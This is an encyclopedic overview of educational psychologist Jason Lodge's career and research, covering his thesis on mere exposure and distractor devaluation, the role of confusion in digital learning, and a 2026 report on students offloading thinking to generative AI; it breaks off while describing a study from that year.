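# Jason M. Lodge: career and research of an educational psychologist at the University of Queensland

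## Training in psychology and university posts

Jason M. Lodge is Professor of Educational Psychology at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia, where he directs the Learning, Instruction, and Technology Lab. He studies how people, mainly university students, learn with digital technology, and much of his work since 2023 has been about generative AI. Policymakers consult him mainly about assessment. Because chatbots can now write passable essays, an essay is weaker evidence of what a student knows. Lodge led work on this problem for the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), Australia's higher education regulator. According to his University of Queensland profile, he also advises UNESCO and the OECD on learning and AI.

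Much of his research concerns digital learning environments, such as online courses, simulations and interactive tutorials. Students often use this software without a teacher present, so they have to do much of the planning, monitoring and adjusting of their study themselves. Psychologists call this self-regulated learning. It depends on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, for example judging whether one has understood something.

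### Career

Lodge is a chef by trade, according to DASSH, the association of Australasian deans of arts, social sciences and humanities. He completed an honours degree in psychology at James Cook University in 2003. His profile on The Conversation, a news site for which academics write, gives the dates of his later posts. He taught psychology at James Cook as a sessional lecturer and principal tutor from 2004 to 2009, then spent 2010 as an associate lecturer at Queensland University of Technology. In 2011 he moved to Griffith University as a lecturer in learning, his first post without psychology in its title. He joined the University of Melbourne as a research fellow in the learning sciences in 2014 and became a senior lecturer there in 2016. He moved to the University of Queensland as an associate professor in 2018.

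Lodge most likely became a full professor between April 2024 and 1 January 2026. The Conversation still listed him as an associate professor in April 2024, and his name does not appear in the University of Queensland's *Academic Promotion Outcomes*, which lists the promotions that took effect on 1 January 2026.

He also continued to study, taking a graduate certificate in tertiary teaching at James Cook in 2009, a master's degree in higher education at Macquarie University in 2011, a business certificate at Monash University in 2013, and a master's degree in learning sciences and technology at the University of Sydney in 2016, when he already held a research post in that field. The Conversation dates his PhD to 2012, while James Cook's repository dates the thesis to 2011. The dates are compatible because he submitted the thesis in June 2011 and signed its declarations in March 2012.

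### The doctoral thesis

The thesis, *Mere exposure to a distracting stimulus* (2011), is a work of laboratory psychology that opens with a practical problem from advertising. Advertisers repeat brand names partly because of the mere exposure effect, in which people tend to like a thing more after seeing it repeatedly, even when seeing it brings no reward. Robert Zajonc named the effect in 1968, and more than 300 experiments had since supported it. The usual explanation is based on processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in a stimulus or a text. On this account, people take in something they have seen before more easily and mistake that ease for liking.

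In the 2000s Jane Raymond and her colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect, called distractor devaluation. After people search for one object among others, they rate the objects they had to ignore less favourably than new ones. Raymond's group proposed that the mind inhibits distractors during the search, and that this inhibition makes people like them less. An advertisement at the edge of a web page is both repeated and ignored, so the two effects should change people's liking for it in opposite directions. Lodge wanted to know whether a single mechanism produces both effects, as in one published model, or whether they are separate.

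Lodge ran eight experiments, mostly on psychology students, using meaningless geometric shapes. In the first, 59 students saw a sequence in which one shape appeared twenty times. They only watched in one session, and in the other they named each shape's colour aloud, which drew attention away from its form. Ten minutes later they picked the shape they liked best out of four. They chose the repeated shape 56% of the time after only watching and 37% of the time after naming colours, where chance was 25%. Divided attention had weakened the liking without turning it into dislike. However, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .049), and Lodge had calculated beforehand that he needed 88 participants.

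Devaluation may require an actual search, so in the second experiment 50 students looked for a target among distractors in a grid. Only 10% named the visible distractor as the shape they liked least, while 64% named one of two new shapes. Exposure therefore seemed to have made students like the distractors more, too.

Dislike first appeared in the third experiment, in which 68 students searched for the letter Z among some 680 letters while a distractor shape flashed up for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for them to recognise it afterwards. When asked which shape they liked least, 54% chose one that shared the distractor's straight or rounded edges, compared with an expected 25%. Yet only 19% chose the distractor itself, and a reaction-time test suggested a slight unconscious liking for it. In a fourth experiment, with 30 usable participants, the distractor and its look-alikes were rated more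 unpleasant than new shapes (4.3 and 4.2 against 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 9), but the reaction-time test was inconclusive. Lodge acknowledges that the results of these two experiments are contradictory.

He then switched to rapid streams of shapes, five a second. Among 60 students, 82% preferred the target when the distractors resembled it and 53% when they did not. This fits the fluency account, since each similar distractor gives extra practice with the target's features. He still found no devaluation. In the sixth experiment, with 30 participants, he found no reliable differences in liking.

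That null result suggested a difference in method. Researchers on mere exposure usually ask for ratings after a pause, whereas researchers on devaluation ask during the task. If the dislike fades quickly, most of Lodge's experiments had tested for it too late. In the seventh experiment, 40 people therefore rated the shapes before, during and after the search. Those who had been told which kind of edge marked a target already rated distractors as more unpleasant than new shapes (5.6 against 3.4) before the first trial, when they had not yet ignored anything. Because this dislike came before any inhibition, inhibition can hardly be its whole cause. In the comparison condition, where the instructions mentioned only colour, the gap narrowly missed significance (p = .067). This is weaker support, because a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not show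 that the two conditions differ. Lodge acknowledges this in the thesis and compares effect sizes instead.

The last experiment, with 28 students, followed the standard devaluation procedure and added a second round of ratings five minutes after the search.

| Mean rating, 0 to 9 | During the search | Five minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness of distractors | 4.72 | 4.10 |
| Unpleasantness of new shapes | 3.54 | 4.00 |
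| Pleasantness of targets | 4.71 | 4.83 |
| Pleasantness of new shapes | 3.53 | 4.03 |

Lodge concluded that devaluation is a temporary rejection that helps people search efficiently and has little bearing on lasting preferences. He considered mere exposure a separate process and still thought fluency explained it best. The figures for distractors support him fairly well, since the gap nearly disappears. The figures for targets are less clear. The gap shrinks only from 1.18 to 0.80, and a real difference could easily have gone undetected because each person gave just one rating of each kind afterwards, compared with about twenty during the search. A temporary rejection also does not explain why the invisible distractors in the third and fourth experiments were still unpopular minutes after the task, a question Lodge left for further research.

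Near the end of the thesis, he writes that a student looking for an answer in a crowded digital learning environment is also conducting a search, and might come to dislike, avoid and forget whatever gets filtered out. None of the eight experiments measured learning, and he offers this as a possibility to investigate.

### The Science of Learning Research Centre

In his acknowledgements, Lodge thanks Ottmar Lipp, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who did similar work. Two years later Lipp led the successful bid for the Science of Learning Research Centre (SLRC), where Lodge later worked during his years in Melbourne. The Australian Research Council gave the centre $16 million over four years, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *ARC awards $16 million to new pathway for education* (2013). The centre opened in November 2013, and the grant record in the Australian Research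 Data Commons listing *Special Research Initiatives* gives an end date of June 2020.

A government advisory group had recommended such a centre in 2009. The centre was meant to bring neuroscientists, cognitive psychologists and education researchers together with teachers to find out which ways of learning work and put the findings into practice. The University of Queensland, the University of Melbourne and the Australian Council for Educational Research led it, and five more universities took part. The University of Queensland's *$16m research centre to boost global teaching* (2013) put the initial team at 27 researchers and named John Hattie, an education researcher at Melbourne, among its leaders. Three state education departments, four overseas universities, the science museum Questacon and a charity, the Benevolent Society, supported the work.

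The visible results of the funding were mainly two experimental classrooms. A later profile, *Science of Learning Research Centre*, describes the one in Melbourne as an ordinary-looking room with a one-way mirror, up to sixteen video cameras and thirty-two microphones. In the Queensland room, researchers could record brain activity, eye movements and bodily responses at the same time. By the time of the profile, the neuroscientist Pankaj Sah had taken over as director and the centre had more than 100 members. The profile also credits one of the centre's school programmes in South Australia with better national test results, but it mentions no comparison group, so it is unknown how much the programme contributed to the improvement.

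Lodge held his fellowship jointly in the SLRC and the Melbourne Centre for the Study of Higher Education. According to his conference biography, HERDSA's *Jason Lodge* (2015), he was interested in the cognitive and emotional factors in learning and in how findings about them could improve teaching and policy. The project on confusion in digital learning environments dates from this period.

### Research for teachers

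Perry Bartlett, then director of the Queensland Brain Institute, promised a "benchtop to blackboard" approach when the SLRC won its grant. Applying laboratory research in classrooms is harder than the phrase suggests, because a laboratory result typically comes from a simple task done once by a volunteer, as in Lodge's own thesis, while a teacher has thirty students and a curriculum to cover over a whole term. Lodge and Jared Cooney Horvath wrote a framework for organising and translating such research, which opens *From the Laboratory to the Classroom* (2017), a book for teachers that they edited with Hattie. In 2018 Lodge, Sah and five colleagues published the *Higher Education Learning Framework*, an attempt at an evidence-informed model of learning for universities. In a 2017 conference paper, Lodge and Kelly Matthews had asked whether evidence-based practice in higher education is possible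 and feasible.

Popular errors about learning, such as the belief in learning styles, are part of the same problem. According to this belief, each student learns best through a preferred channel such as pictures or speech. Experiments have given little support to teaching this way, but the belief is common among teachers. Lodge discussed it in a 2017 article with Louise Hansen and David Cottrell, who had supervised his thesis.

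Learning styles often figure in lists of neuromyths, false beliefs about the brain that circulate in education. In 2018, Horvath, Lodge, Hattie and two colleagues tested whether teachers who hold such beliefs teach worse, by comparing award-winning teachers with others on their knowledge of the brain. The paper's title, as given in the University of Queensland's list of Lodge's publications, states their conclusion, "On the irrelevance of neuromyths to teacher effectiveness". A teaching award is a rough measure of effectiveness, and a comparison of groups cannot show what would happen if a particular teacher gave up a false belief. Still, the result casts doubt on attempts to improve teaching by correcting teachers' neuroscience. If good teachers can be wrong about the brain, research is more likely to help them through methods they can use.

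Lodge told The Educator, in *How learning sciences are inspiring Australia's future teachers*, that his main strategy in his classes for future teachers is retrieval practice, which strengthens a memory by testing it. He also practises it himself by trying, with his teaching assistant, to recall every student's name and seat after a workshop. He sees learning their names as a way of getting to know them. When he won a university teaching award in 2023, he said in the University of Queensland's *Inspiring future teachers with learning science* (2023) that he wants students to experience learning science strategies they can later use in their own classrooms.

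### The Queensland lab and public roles

At Queensland, Lodge's lab studies self-regulated learning and co-regulated learning, in which people help steer one another's study. His doctoral students are investigating questions such as whether people learn differently from print and digital text. He is also Principal Practitioner, Generative AI, in the university's teaching institute, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Jason Lodge* page. Alongside his policy work, his recent research includes cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid, such as a list or an AI system, to reduce mental work.

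He edits the journal *Student Success* and previously led the *Australasian Journal of Educational Technology* as editor. His awards include the Australian Psychological Society's prize for distinguished contribution to psychological education, a national award for leadership in digital learning in 2023, and an Australian Award for University Teaching in 2025. He also advises the national ministerial task force on AI in education. His University of Queensland profile credits him with more than 100 journal articles, over 9,000 citations, more than $5.3 million in competitive funding and a place among the top 2% of scientists worldwide. It also claims that the TEQSA framework has informed assessment policy and practice globally. This is his employer's judgement, and citation counts cannot confirm it because they measure use by other researchers, not changes at universities.

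## Confusion as a part of learning in digital environments

In a small class, an experienced teacher can usually see when students are confused. They frown or scratch their heads, and the teacher slows down or gives a hint. Online simulations usually do not detect these signs or respond to them, so a confused student may stay stuck, become frustrated and quit.

Lodge and his colleagues at the SLRC worked on this problem from 2014 to 2017. According to Melbourne CSHE's *Predicting learner confusion for enhanced feedback and self-regulation*, they wanted to give students real-time feedback during activities in digital learning environments. In Teacher magazine's *Confusion and uncertainty in the classroom*, Lodge credits the starting idea to two colleagues, Gregor Kennedy and Lori Lockyer. He also explains that the team did not want to remove all confusion, because people who hold a wrong idea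 often have to take it partly apart before they can correct it, and this can be confusing. Software that intervened at the first sign of confusion might therefore prevent some learning. The team needed to know when confusion helps and whether a computer could detect when it does.

### What confusion is

Confusion is an epistemic emotion, a feeling about one's own knowledge or understanding. It differs from difficulty, which is a property of the task. A long multiplication problem is difficult, but it need not confuse anyone who knows the method. People become confused when new information conflicts with what they believe or when they cannot make sense of it.

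How readers respond to unfamiliar material also depends on their background knowledge. *Confusion* (D'Mello & Graesser, 2014), a handbook chapter by two American researchers whose work the Australian project drew on, describes an experiment with unfamiliar poems. Readers with the necessary background found the poems interesting, while those without it found them confusing.

Frustration and boredom tend to come after confusion. D'Mello and Graesser tracked the feelings of students using AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. The students mostly moved between neighbouring states in the sequence engagement, confusion, frustration, boredom. Confused students typically either re-engaged or became frustrated, and seldom went straight to boredom. Confusion is also common. D'Mello combined 24 studies of 1,740 people learning with technology and found it about as frequent as boredom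 and somewhat more frequent than frustration.

### The zones of optimal and sub-optimal confusion

The project's main theoretical product is a model of how confusion starts and ends. In *Understanding Difficulties and Resulting Confusion in Learning*, Lodge, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) begin with a learning event designed to cause cognitive disequilibrium, a term from Jean Piaget's work on child development for the imbalance that arises when new information does not fit a person's existing ideas. Their example is a physics video built around students' misconceptions, of the kind used in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008).

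A juggling script from a related study, Muller, Bewes and colleagues' *Saying the wrong thing* (2007), can illustrate each step. Suppose a student believes that a juggler's hand gives the ball an upward force that stays with it and gradually fades, until gravity takes over at the top. In the designed event, the narrator describes this belief and then rejects it, explaining that gravity is the only force on the ball once it has left the hand, if one ignores air resistance. The clash with the student's belief is the disequilibrium. The student reaches an impasse when he or she wonders how the ball can keep rising with nothing pushing it up, and has no answer. A student engaged enough to experience the impasse as confusing enters the zone of optimal confusion.

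The outcome depends largely on whether the student takes the confusion as a cue to change strategy. The student might sketch the ball's speed and the forces on it separately, notice that gravity has been slowing the ball all the way up, and realize that the ball can move upward without an upward force. This resolves the confusion and changes the student's idea of motion. Alternatively, the student might replay the clip five times, get no further and conclude that physics is not for them. Lodge and colleagues call this the zone of sub-optimal confusion, where persistent confusion can turn into frustration or boredom.

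Arthur Graesser coined "zone of optimal confusion" in 2011, and he and D'Mello had already given the zone a more formal outline. In their account, confusion is potentially useful when both of these conditions hold:

- T<sub>a</sub> ≤ severity of the discrepancy < T<sub>b</sub>
- D<sub>a</sub> < duration of the confusion < D<sub>b</sub>

Below T<sub>a</sub> the learner does not notice the discrepancy, and above T<sub>b</sub> the learner is bewildered. If the confusion lasts less than D<sub>a</sub>, the learner has turned to something else without trying to resolve it. If it lasts longer than D<sub>b</sub>, the learner risks becoming frustrated. Lodge and colleagues built on this by paying more attention to lesson design, including what starts the confusion and what might help end it.

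Neither group put numbers on these boundaries. D'Mello and Graesser left that to future work and expected the values to depend on the learner, the material and the task. Without numbers, the model is hard to refute, because one can always decide afterwards that helpful confusion fell inside the zone and harmful confusion fell outside it. The model's claim that confusion has to be resolved to be useful is more specific and easier to test.

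### Related theories of difficulty

Lodge and colleagues compared the model with several older ideas. Desirable difficulties, a term from Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, slow learners down at first but improve what they remember later. Productive failure is Manu Kapur's method of letting students attempt a problem before teaching them how to solve it. In one of his studies, students who tried mathematics problems first, and often failed, learned more than students who were taught first. Kurt VanLehn's theory of impasse-driven learning holds that getting stuck pushes students to repair their own knowledge or seek help. He and his colleagues found that students in physics tutoring sessions rarely learned a concept without first reaching an impasse, whatever the tutor explained.

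Lodge and colleagues consider cognitive disequilibrium a likely common mechanism. This explanation fits VanLehn's and Kapur's work fairly well, but it fits desirable difficulties less well, because these can improve memory without challenging any belief. In one experiment, for example, people recalled words better after studying them upside down, which made the words harder to read but did not contradict anything the readers thought.

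A difficulty can also turn out not to be desirable. *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)* (Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan, 2011) reported that people remembered material better when they had studied it in a hard-to-read font. The proposed explanation was that low processing fluency slowed readers down and made them process the text more deeply. Later attempts to replicate the effect failed, including one by Ralf Rummer and colleagues in 2016. These failures undermine the simpler view that making material harder makes people learn more, but not the confusion model, which gives no reason to expect a benefit from a hard-to-read font.

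### Evidence for and against

The best-known evidence that confusion can help learning comes from two experiments in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) by D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues. The experiments had 64 and 76 participants, according to Mempowered, a website about memory and learning. Participants discussed example studies, many of them flawed, with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some trials the characters contradicted each other and asked the participant who was right. The program later corrected all the false statements.

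Students who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more than in trials without contradictions, and they were also better at finding flaws in very different studies. The contradictions did not help students who weren't confused. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but the researchers could assign only contradictions, not confusion, so the confused students may simply have been the ones who paid attention to the disagreement. Because students were reluctant to admit confusion, the researchers judged who was confused partly from answers given just after a contradiction. D'Mello and Graesser attribute the benefit to the thinking that accompanies confusion, not to the feeling.

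Muller and colleagues' 2007 experiment was larger and closer to how students ordinarily study. They randomly assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to one of four online videos about Newton's first two laws. The "refutation" video added common misconceptions to a short lecture and explained why they were wrong. In the "dialogue" video, a student voiced the same misconceptions and a tutor helped correct them. Students took the same 26-question test before and after watching.

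| Video | Length (min:s) | Students | Mean gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 7:02 | 91 | 1.77 |
| Lecture with extra facts | 11:22 | 95 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 4.77 |

Compared with the short lecture, the effect sizes were 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue, which are large for a video of about ten minutes. Extra time cannot explain these effects, since the lecture with extra facts was as long as the dialogue. Students with little background in physics benefited most. The differences were not statistically significant among the most advanced students, but hearing about misconceptions did not hinder their learning. Muller excluded 314 of the 678 students who started, for reasons such as not finishing the test or watching several videos. The four groups remained similar in size, so the exclusions probably did not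 distort the comparison much.

Lodge and colleagues write that students in the refutation group reported more confusion, but Muller's 2007 study did not measure it. The study did not measure mental effort either, though Muller recommended that future studies do so. The experiment is good evidence that discussing misconceptions in a video works, but only indirect evidence that it works because of confusion.

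By contrast, Andres, Rodrigo and colleagues (2014), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Confusion Among Students Using Newton's Playground*, observed 48 high school students in the Philippines playing a physics game. More confused students earned fewer gold badges, which the game awards for solving a problem with few objects. Lodge and colleagues take this to mean that confusion impaired problem solving. However, this finding is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since students who cannot solve a problem tend to become confused. Badges also measure success in the game, which is not the same as learning physics.

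Poehnl and Bogner (2013) provide a better test in *Cognitive Load and Alternative Conceptions in Learning Genetics*. They taught genetics to 398 German ninth-graders and included common misconceptions in some groups' lessons. Those groups showed no significant long-term increase in the number of scientific ideas they had learned. Pöhnl's (2012) dissertation, *Lernen mit Schülervorstellungen unter Berücksichtigung der Cognitive Load Theorie*, adds that these students had to make more mental effort and that those who already knew a lot seemed to suffer most.

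Lodge and colleagues suggest that ninth-graders may be less able than university students to regulate their own learning. The design of the lesson offers a more direct explanation. Muller's students heard a wrong idea and then an explanation of why it was wrong, whereas Pöhnl activated students' misconceptions and deliberately did not encourage them to work through them. The difference in results is what one would expect if confusion has to be resolved. But the studies also differed in subject, age group and the timing of the tests, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

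D'Mello and Graesser studied the resolution of confusion more directly by asking people to work out why devices such as doorbells had broken down. Participants then watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been from moment to moment. Those whose confusion rose and then fell did better on a later comprehension test than those whose confusion kept rising. This supports the model too, although people who are good at understanding devices would probably both resolve their confusion and score well.

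### Detecting confusion

If resolving confusion matters, software has to detect it before it can determine whether to help. The SLRC team's methods included brain imaging, recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG), eye tracking and data mining. *Inside Out* (Arguel, Lockyer and colleagues, 2017), a review that Lodge co-wrote, covers ways to detect confusion.

The simplest way to detect confusion is to ask students, but this interrupts them and they may not want to answer honestly. They also rarely volunteer that they are confused. D'Mello and Graesser found only one explicit "I'm confused" among 1,167 student responses to AutoTutor.

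Faces are more informative. A lowered brow is the best facial sign of confusion, and software can detect it through an ordinary webcam. In a study of elderly people watching medical instruction videos, such software was more accurate than human observers. In a flight simulator, electrodes on the face detected confusion even when no change of expression was visible, but few students would wear them to study at home.

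Bodily signals have the same practical problem, and they are often ambiguous. Skin conductance, for example, rises with almost any strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant. In one study, a simple EEG headset identified confused viewers of online lectures about as well as trained observers did, but Arguel and colleagues called the results weak. They expected combinations of signals to work better than any single one, and noted that most of the evidence came from laboratories.

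The team's eye-tracking study, which Mariya Pachman led, was a proof of concept with visual puzzles. It suggested that the way people visually search a puzzle can give early cues that they are confused. Puzzles make such cues easier to interpret because a researcher knows which parts of the picture matter for the solution. This is harder to know for a page of text or an open-ended simulation, and good eye trackers were too expensive for students working remotely.

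The most practical source was therefore the records that learning software already keeps, such as clicks and the time between them. In 2016 Kennedy and Lodge tracked students as they overcame misconceptions, and found traces suggesting that some had reached unproductive confusion. Long gaps between actions might indicate boredom, and rapid cycling through activities might indicate frustration.

The team also found that confidence mattered more than they had expected. Lodge told Teacher magazine that overconfident students tend to continue with a wrong idea and never reach an impasse, while students with too little confidence may give up when they reach one. Click data showing steady progress can therefore come from a student who understands the material or from one who has misunderstood it.

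### Can software tell which confusion will be productive?

In 2017, Arguel, Lodge and colleagues wrote that it seems impossible to distinguish constructive from non-constructive confusion while it is happening. They argued that both feel the same to the learner, and that researchers apply the label once they know the outcome. They hoped that the duration or intensity of confusion might help predict that outcome. A year later, Lodge and colleagues still described real-time detection as an open challenge, partly because the point at which confusion becomes unproductive varies widely between students. However, they saw some emerging evidence that data from learning software could help.

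Part of the difficulty is that some warning signs also accompany successful learning. A student who has not clicked for two minutes may be bored, or may be working out why the ball keeps rising. In another experiment that D'Mello and Graesser describe, a computer tutor told students their correct answers were wrong. These students took longer to respond and spent more time reading an explanation, and those who reported being confused learned more than students who got accurate feedback. A program that intervened at every delay would have interrupted them at the wrong moment.

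Other signals are clearer but come too late, when a hint is less useful. In a study of anagrams, people's skin conductance dropped when the problems became so hard that they gave up. Arguel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they may have left the zone of optimal confusion.

In a later study, *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey and colleagues (2019) used software logs to infer the feelings of students who were studying examples that contained errors. These students were more confused and frustrated than the comparison group, and they learned more. The result supports teaching with errors and weakens the assumption that frustration is a sign of failure. But a difference between groups still does not show which confused students are about to succeed, and a program would need that information before stepping in.

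Some software can judge performance instead of emotion. Surgical training simulators, which Lodge has also studied, can prompt trainees who depart from a known procedure. This is harder when the goal is to understand a concept, because students can go wrong in many ways and may need to do so for a while.

Lodge and colleagues also propose teaching students that confusion is normal and a cue to try a different approach. This advice is easy to give, requires no detection of confusion, and follows from the model, in which students leave the zone by changing strategy. It also addresses an objection the psychologist Carol Dweck raised in 1986, that students with low confidence take confusion as proof that they lack ability. However, none of the experiments above tested whether this advice changes what students do when they get stuck.

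## Metacognition and handing mental work to AI

In the confusion project, overconfident students often continued with a wrong idea because they thought they already understood. Lodge has long been interested in how students misjudge their own understanding, and his recent work on AI builds on that interest.

### How students misjudge their own learning

In *Prior knowledge, confidence and understanding in interactive tutorials and simulations*, Lodge and Kennedy (2015) compared how confident students felt with how much they learned. In their first study, 30 University of Melbourne students with little background in biomedicine worked through a tutorial on how drugs act on the body. Second-year biomedical students normally use this tutorial, so it was hard for beginners. After each screen, the students rated their confidence and the difficulty of the material. They reported low confidence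 and some confusion, but their average score on a multiple-choice test rose from 7.6, slightly worse than guessing, to 10.9.

In the second study, 50 students learned about blood alcohol concentration, a more familiar topic. Half could change the factors in a simulation, while the other half watched the same factors change. Both groups were highly confident and found the material easy. Their scores also improved, and Lodge and Kennedy judged the improvement similar to that in the first study.

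This comparison is informal, since the studies used different topics, tests and people. Lodge and Kennedy also did not report whether the more confident students within each study learned more. Still, the results suggest that confidence depends partly on how familiar a topic feels and is a poor guide to how much someone is learning. Confidence can be too high or too low, and Lodge and Kennedy thought the first group may have underestimated their ability to learn.

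Good recall straight after studying can also mislead. According to SBS's *Research finds binge watching affects your long term memory*, *The impact of binge watching on memory and perceived comprehension* (2017), by Jared Horvath, Lodge and colleagues, studied 51 students who watched a BBC Cold War drama. Some binge-watched it, while others watched it daily or weekly. The Independent reported that the students had to press the space bar whenever a character lit a cigarette or poured a drink, to prove they were paying attention. The binge-watchers remembered the most a day after finishing but forgot the fastest over the following 140 days.

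Horvath compared binge-watchers to students who cram before exams, according to SBS's *Binge-watchers enjoy TV shows less*. Students who binge-watched recorded lectures prompted the study. It is weak evidence about coursework because it had only about 17 people per group and used a television plot as the material. However, its result agrees with many older experiments in which people remembered more when they spread their study over time.

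The misjudgement that matters most for Lodge's work on AI is the illusion of competence, in which people overestimate how much they have learned, often because the material was easy to take in. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues found that students thought they had learned more from a fluent instructor when they had not. Lodge's thesis described a similar mechanism, in which people mistook processing fluency for liking rather than for learning. Someone who watches a polished video without stumbling gets little warning that they could not explain the material unaided.

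### Why AI is not like a calculator

In their 2023 paper *It's not like a calculator*, Lodge, Yang, Furze and Dawson rejected the common comparison between generative AI and the calculator, which schools came to accept. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and what the result means. A chatbot can do this thinking too, because it can summarise, analyse, criticise and explain.

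*Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) compares studying with AI to a group project, in which a student can benefit from working with the others or let the smartest member do everything.

### The argument of the 2026 report

Leslie Loble is an industry professor at the University of Technology Sydney and a former deputy secretary of the New South Wales education department. She and Lodge wrote the report, published in March 2026, mainly for schools. Its subject is cognitive offloading, which includes such ordinary habits as writing a to-do list. Their argument has five premises, most of which come from cognitive load theory, an account of how the limits of memory affect teaching:

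1. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, can process very few new items at once, perhaps four. Long-term memory has no practical limit. Experts outperform beginners because they have more organised knowledge in long-term memory, not because they have a better working memory.
2. Building lasting knowledge takes effort. In a 2025 classroom study by Duplice, language students remembered words better when they had to produce them from a cue than when they only reviewed them. This is an example of a desirable difficulty.
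3. Some of the effort in studying is incidental, such as making sense of a badly laid-out worksheet. This is extraneous load. Offloading it helps, because it frees working memory for the material.
4. The rest is intrinsic load, the difficulty of the material itself, which includes the work of building knowledge. A student who offloads this skips the part that produces learning.
5. Fluent output hides the harm. A student who has a good essay on the screen feels competent, sees no reason to think further and relies on AI again next time.

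The result is the performance paradox, in which AI improves a student's work on a task while reducing what the student learns from it.

Metacognition matters because students choose what to offload. They weigh the effort of doing something themselves against the ease of handing it over, often unconsciously, and they choose badly if they misjudge what they know. Students can also offload the planning and checking of their own work. Fan and colleagues called this "metacognitive laziness" in 2024, after an experiment that randomly assigned students to different kinds of help with a writing task.

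Lodge and Loble illustrate the two kinds of offloading with a student writing an essay. The student benefits from asking AI to check the grammar, rephrase a sentence or suggest counter-arguments to a thesis the student already has, because this leaves more attention for evidence and structure. Asking AI to write an essay about the causes of World War I harms learning, because the student never has to recall, analyse or connect anything.

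The extreme cases are clear, but the boundary between them is not. Lodge and Loble include coming up with ideas among the things a student loses by outsourcing an essay, yet they consider asking for counter-arguments helpful. Grammar is incidental in a history essay but may be the main point of a language exercise. A teacher therefore has to decide which work is extraneous for each assignment, based on what the student is supposed to learn.

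### What the main studies found

The best evidence that AI can harm learning comes from a randomised experiment. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems, then took an exam without aids. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

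During practice, some classes used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and common mistakes and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The remaining classes had only their notes and textbooks.

| Group | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
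| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base users did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. GPT Tutor users did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam, so GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm.

The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered this correctly only 51% of the time. But its mistakes explained little of the poor exam results, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students using it as a crutch. If so, more accurate models will not solve the problem. The students' impressions fit the illusion of competence, since GPT Base users did not think they had learned less and GPT Tutor users wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

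Lodge and Loble describe this result as harm to long-term learning, which goes beyond the evidence. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment shows that GPT Base users learned less from practice, but it did not measure how much anyone remembered weeks later.

Their main evidence for beneficial offloading is Hong, Vate-U-Lan and Viriyavejakul's *Cognitive Offload Instruction with Generative AI* (2025), a 12-week study of 240 first-year university students learning to write essays in English. One group let AI do lower-order writing tasks and concentrated on analysis and evaluation. These students improved more on standardised tests of critical thinking than students who received traditional instruction, and they wrote better essays. But the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start. The AI group also criticised the AI's ideas, revised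 with peers and kept reflective journals, any of which could have improved their critical thinking even without offloading.

Lodge and Loble also cite *Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays* (2024), in which Yang, Raković and colleagues analysed 1,445 writing sessions. Writers who often revised the AI's suggestions produced texts with more sophisticated vocabulary, more complex sentences and better cohesion. Texts got worse on these measures when writers often accepted suggestions unchanged. Lodge and Loble take frequent revision as a sign that a writer wanted to learn, and frequent acceptance without changes as a sign that the writer only wanted to finish.

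This reading is speculative. The sessions came from 63 paid crowdworkers, not students, and Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the texts, not the writers' goals or learning. They used statistical methods to estimate cause and effect, but the writers chose how to use the suggestions, so better writers may have revised more. The suggestions came from GPT-3, which is much weaker than today's models. Accepting a current model's text unchanged might well improve an essay by these measures, even if the writer learned nothing.

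Some of the report's other evidence is correlational. In a study of 666 people, Gerlich (2025) found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, and that offloading statistically explained the link. Ejaz and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 350 university students, who rated their own critical thinking. Both results could arise because people who dislike or struggle with demanding thinking use AI more.

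### Studies that find learning gains

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that AI improves learning. Lodge and Loble object that the underlying studies often measured short-term performance with support rather than what students could later do alone. The objection holds for any study in which students still had AI during the final test. But Lodge and Loble also count post-tests and exams as short-term performance. Bastani's exam was a test of this kind, taken unaided on the same day, and if it counts as evidence of harm, similar tests should also count as evidence of benefit.

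Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer interventions. The gains therefore don't obviously fade as the novelty wears off, although the length of an intervention is a poor measure of how long students remember its content.

A newer experiment tests the reply more directly. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and most of the AI use was ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay.

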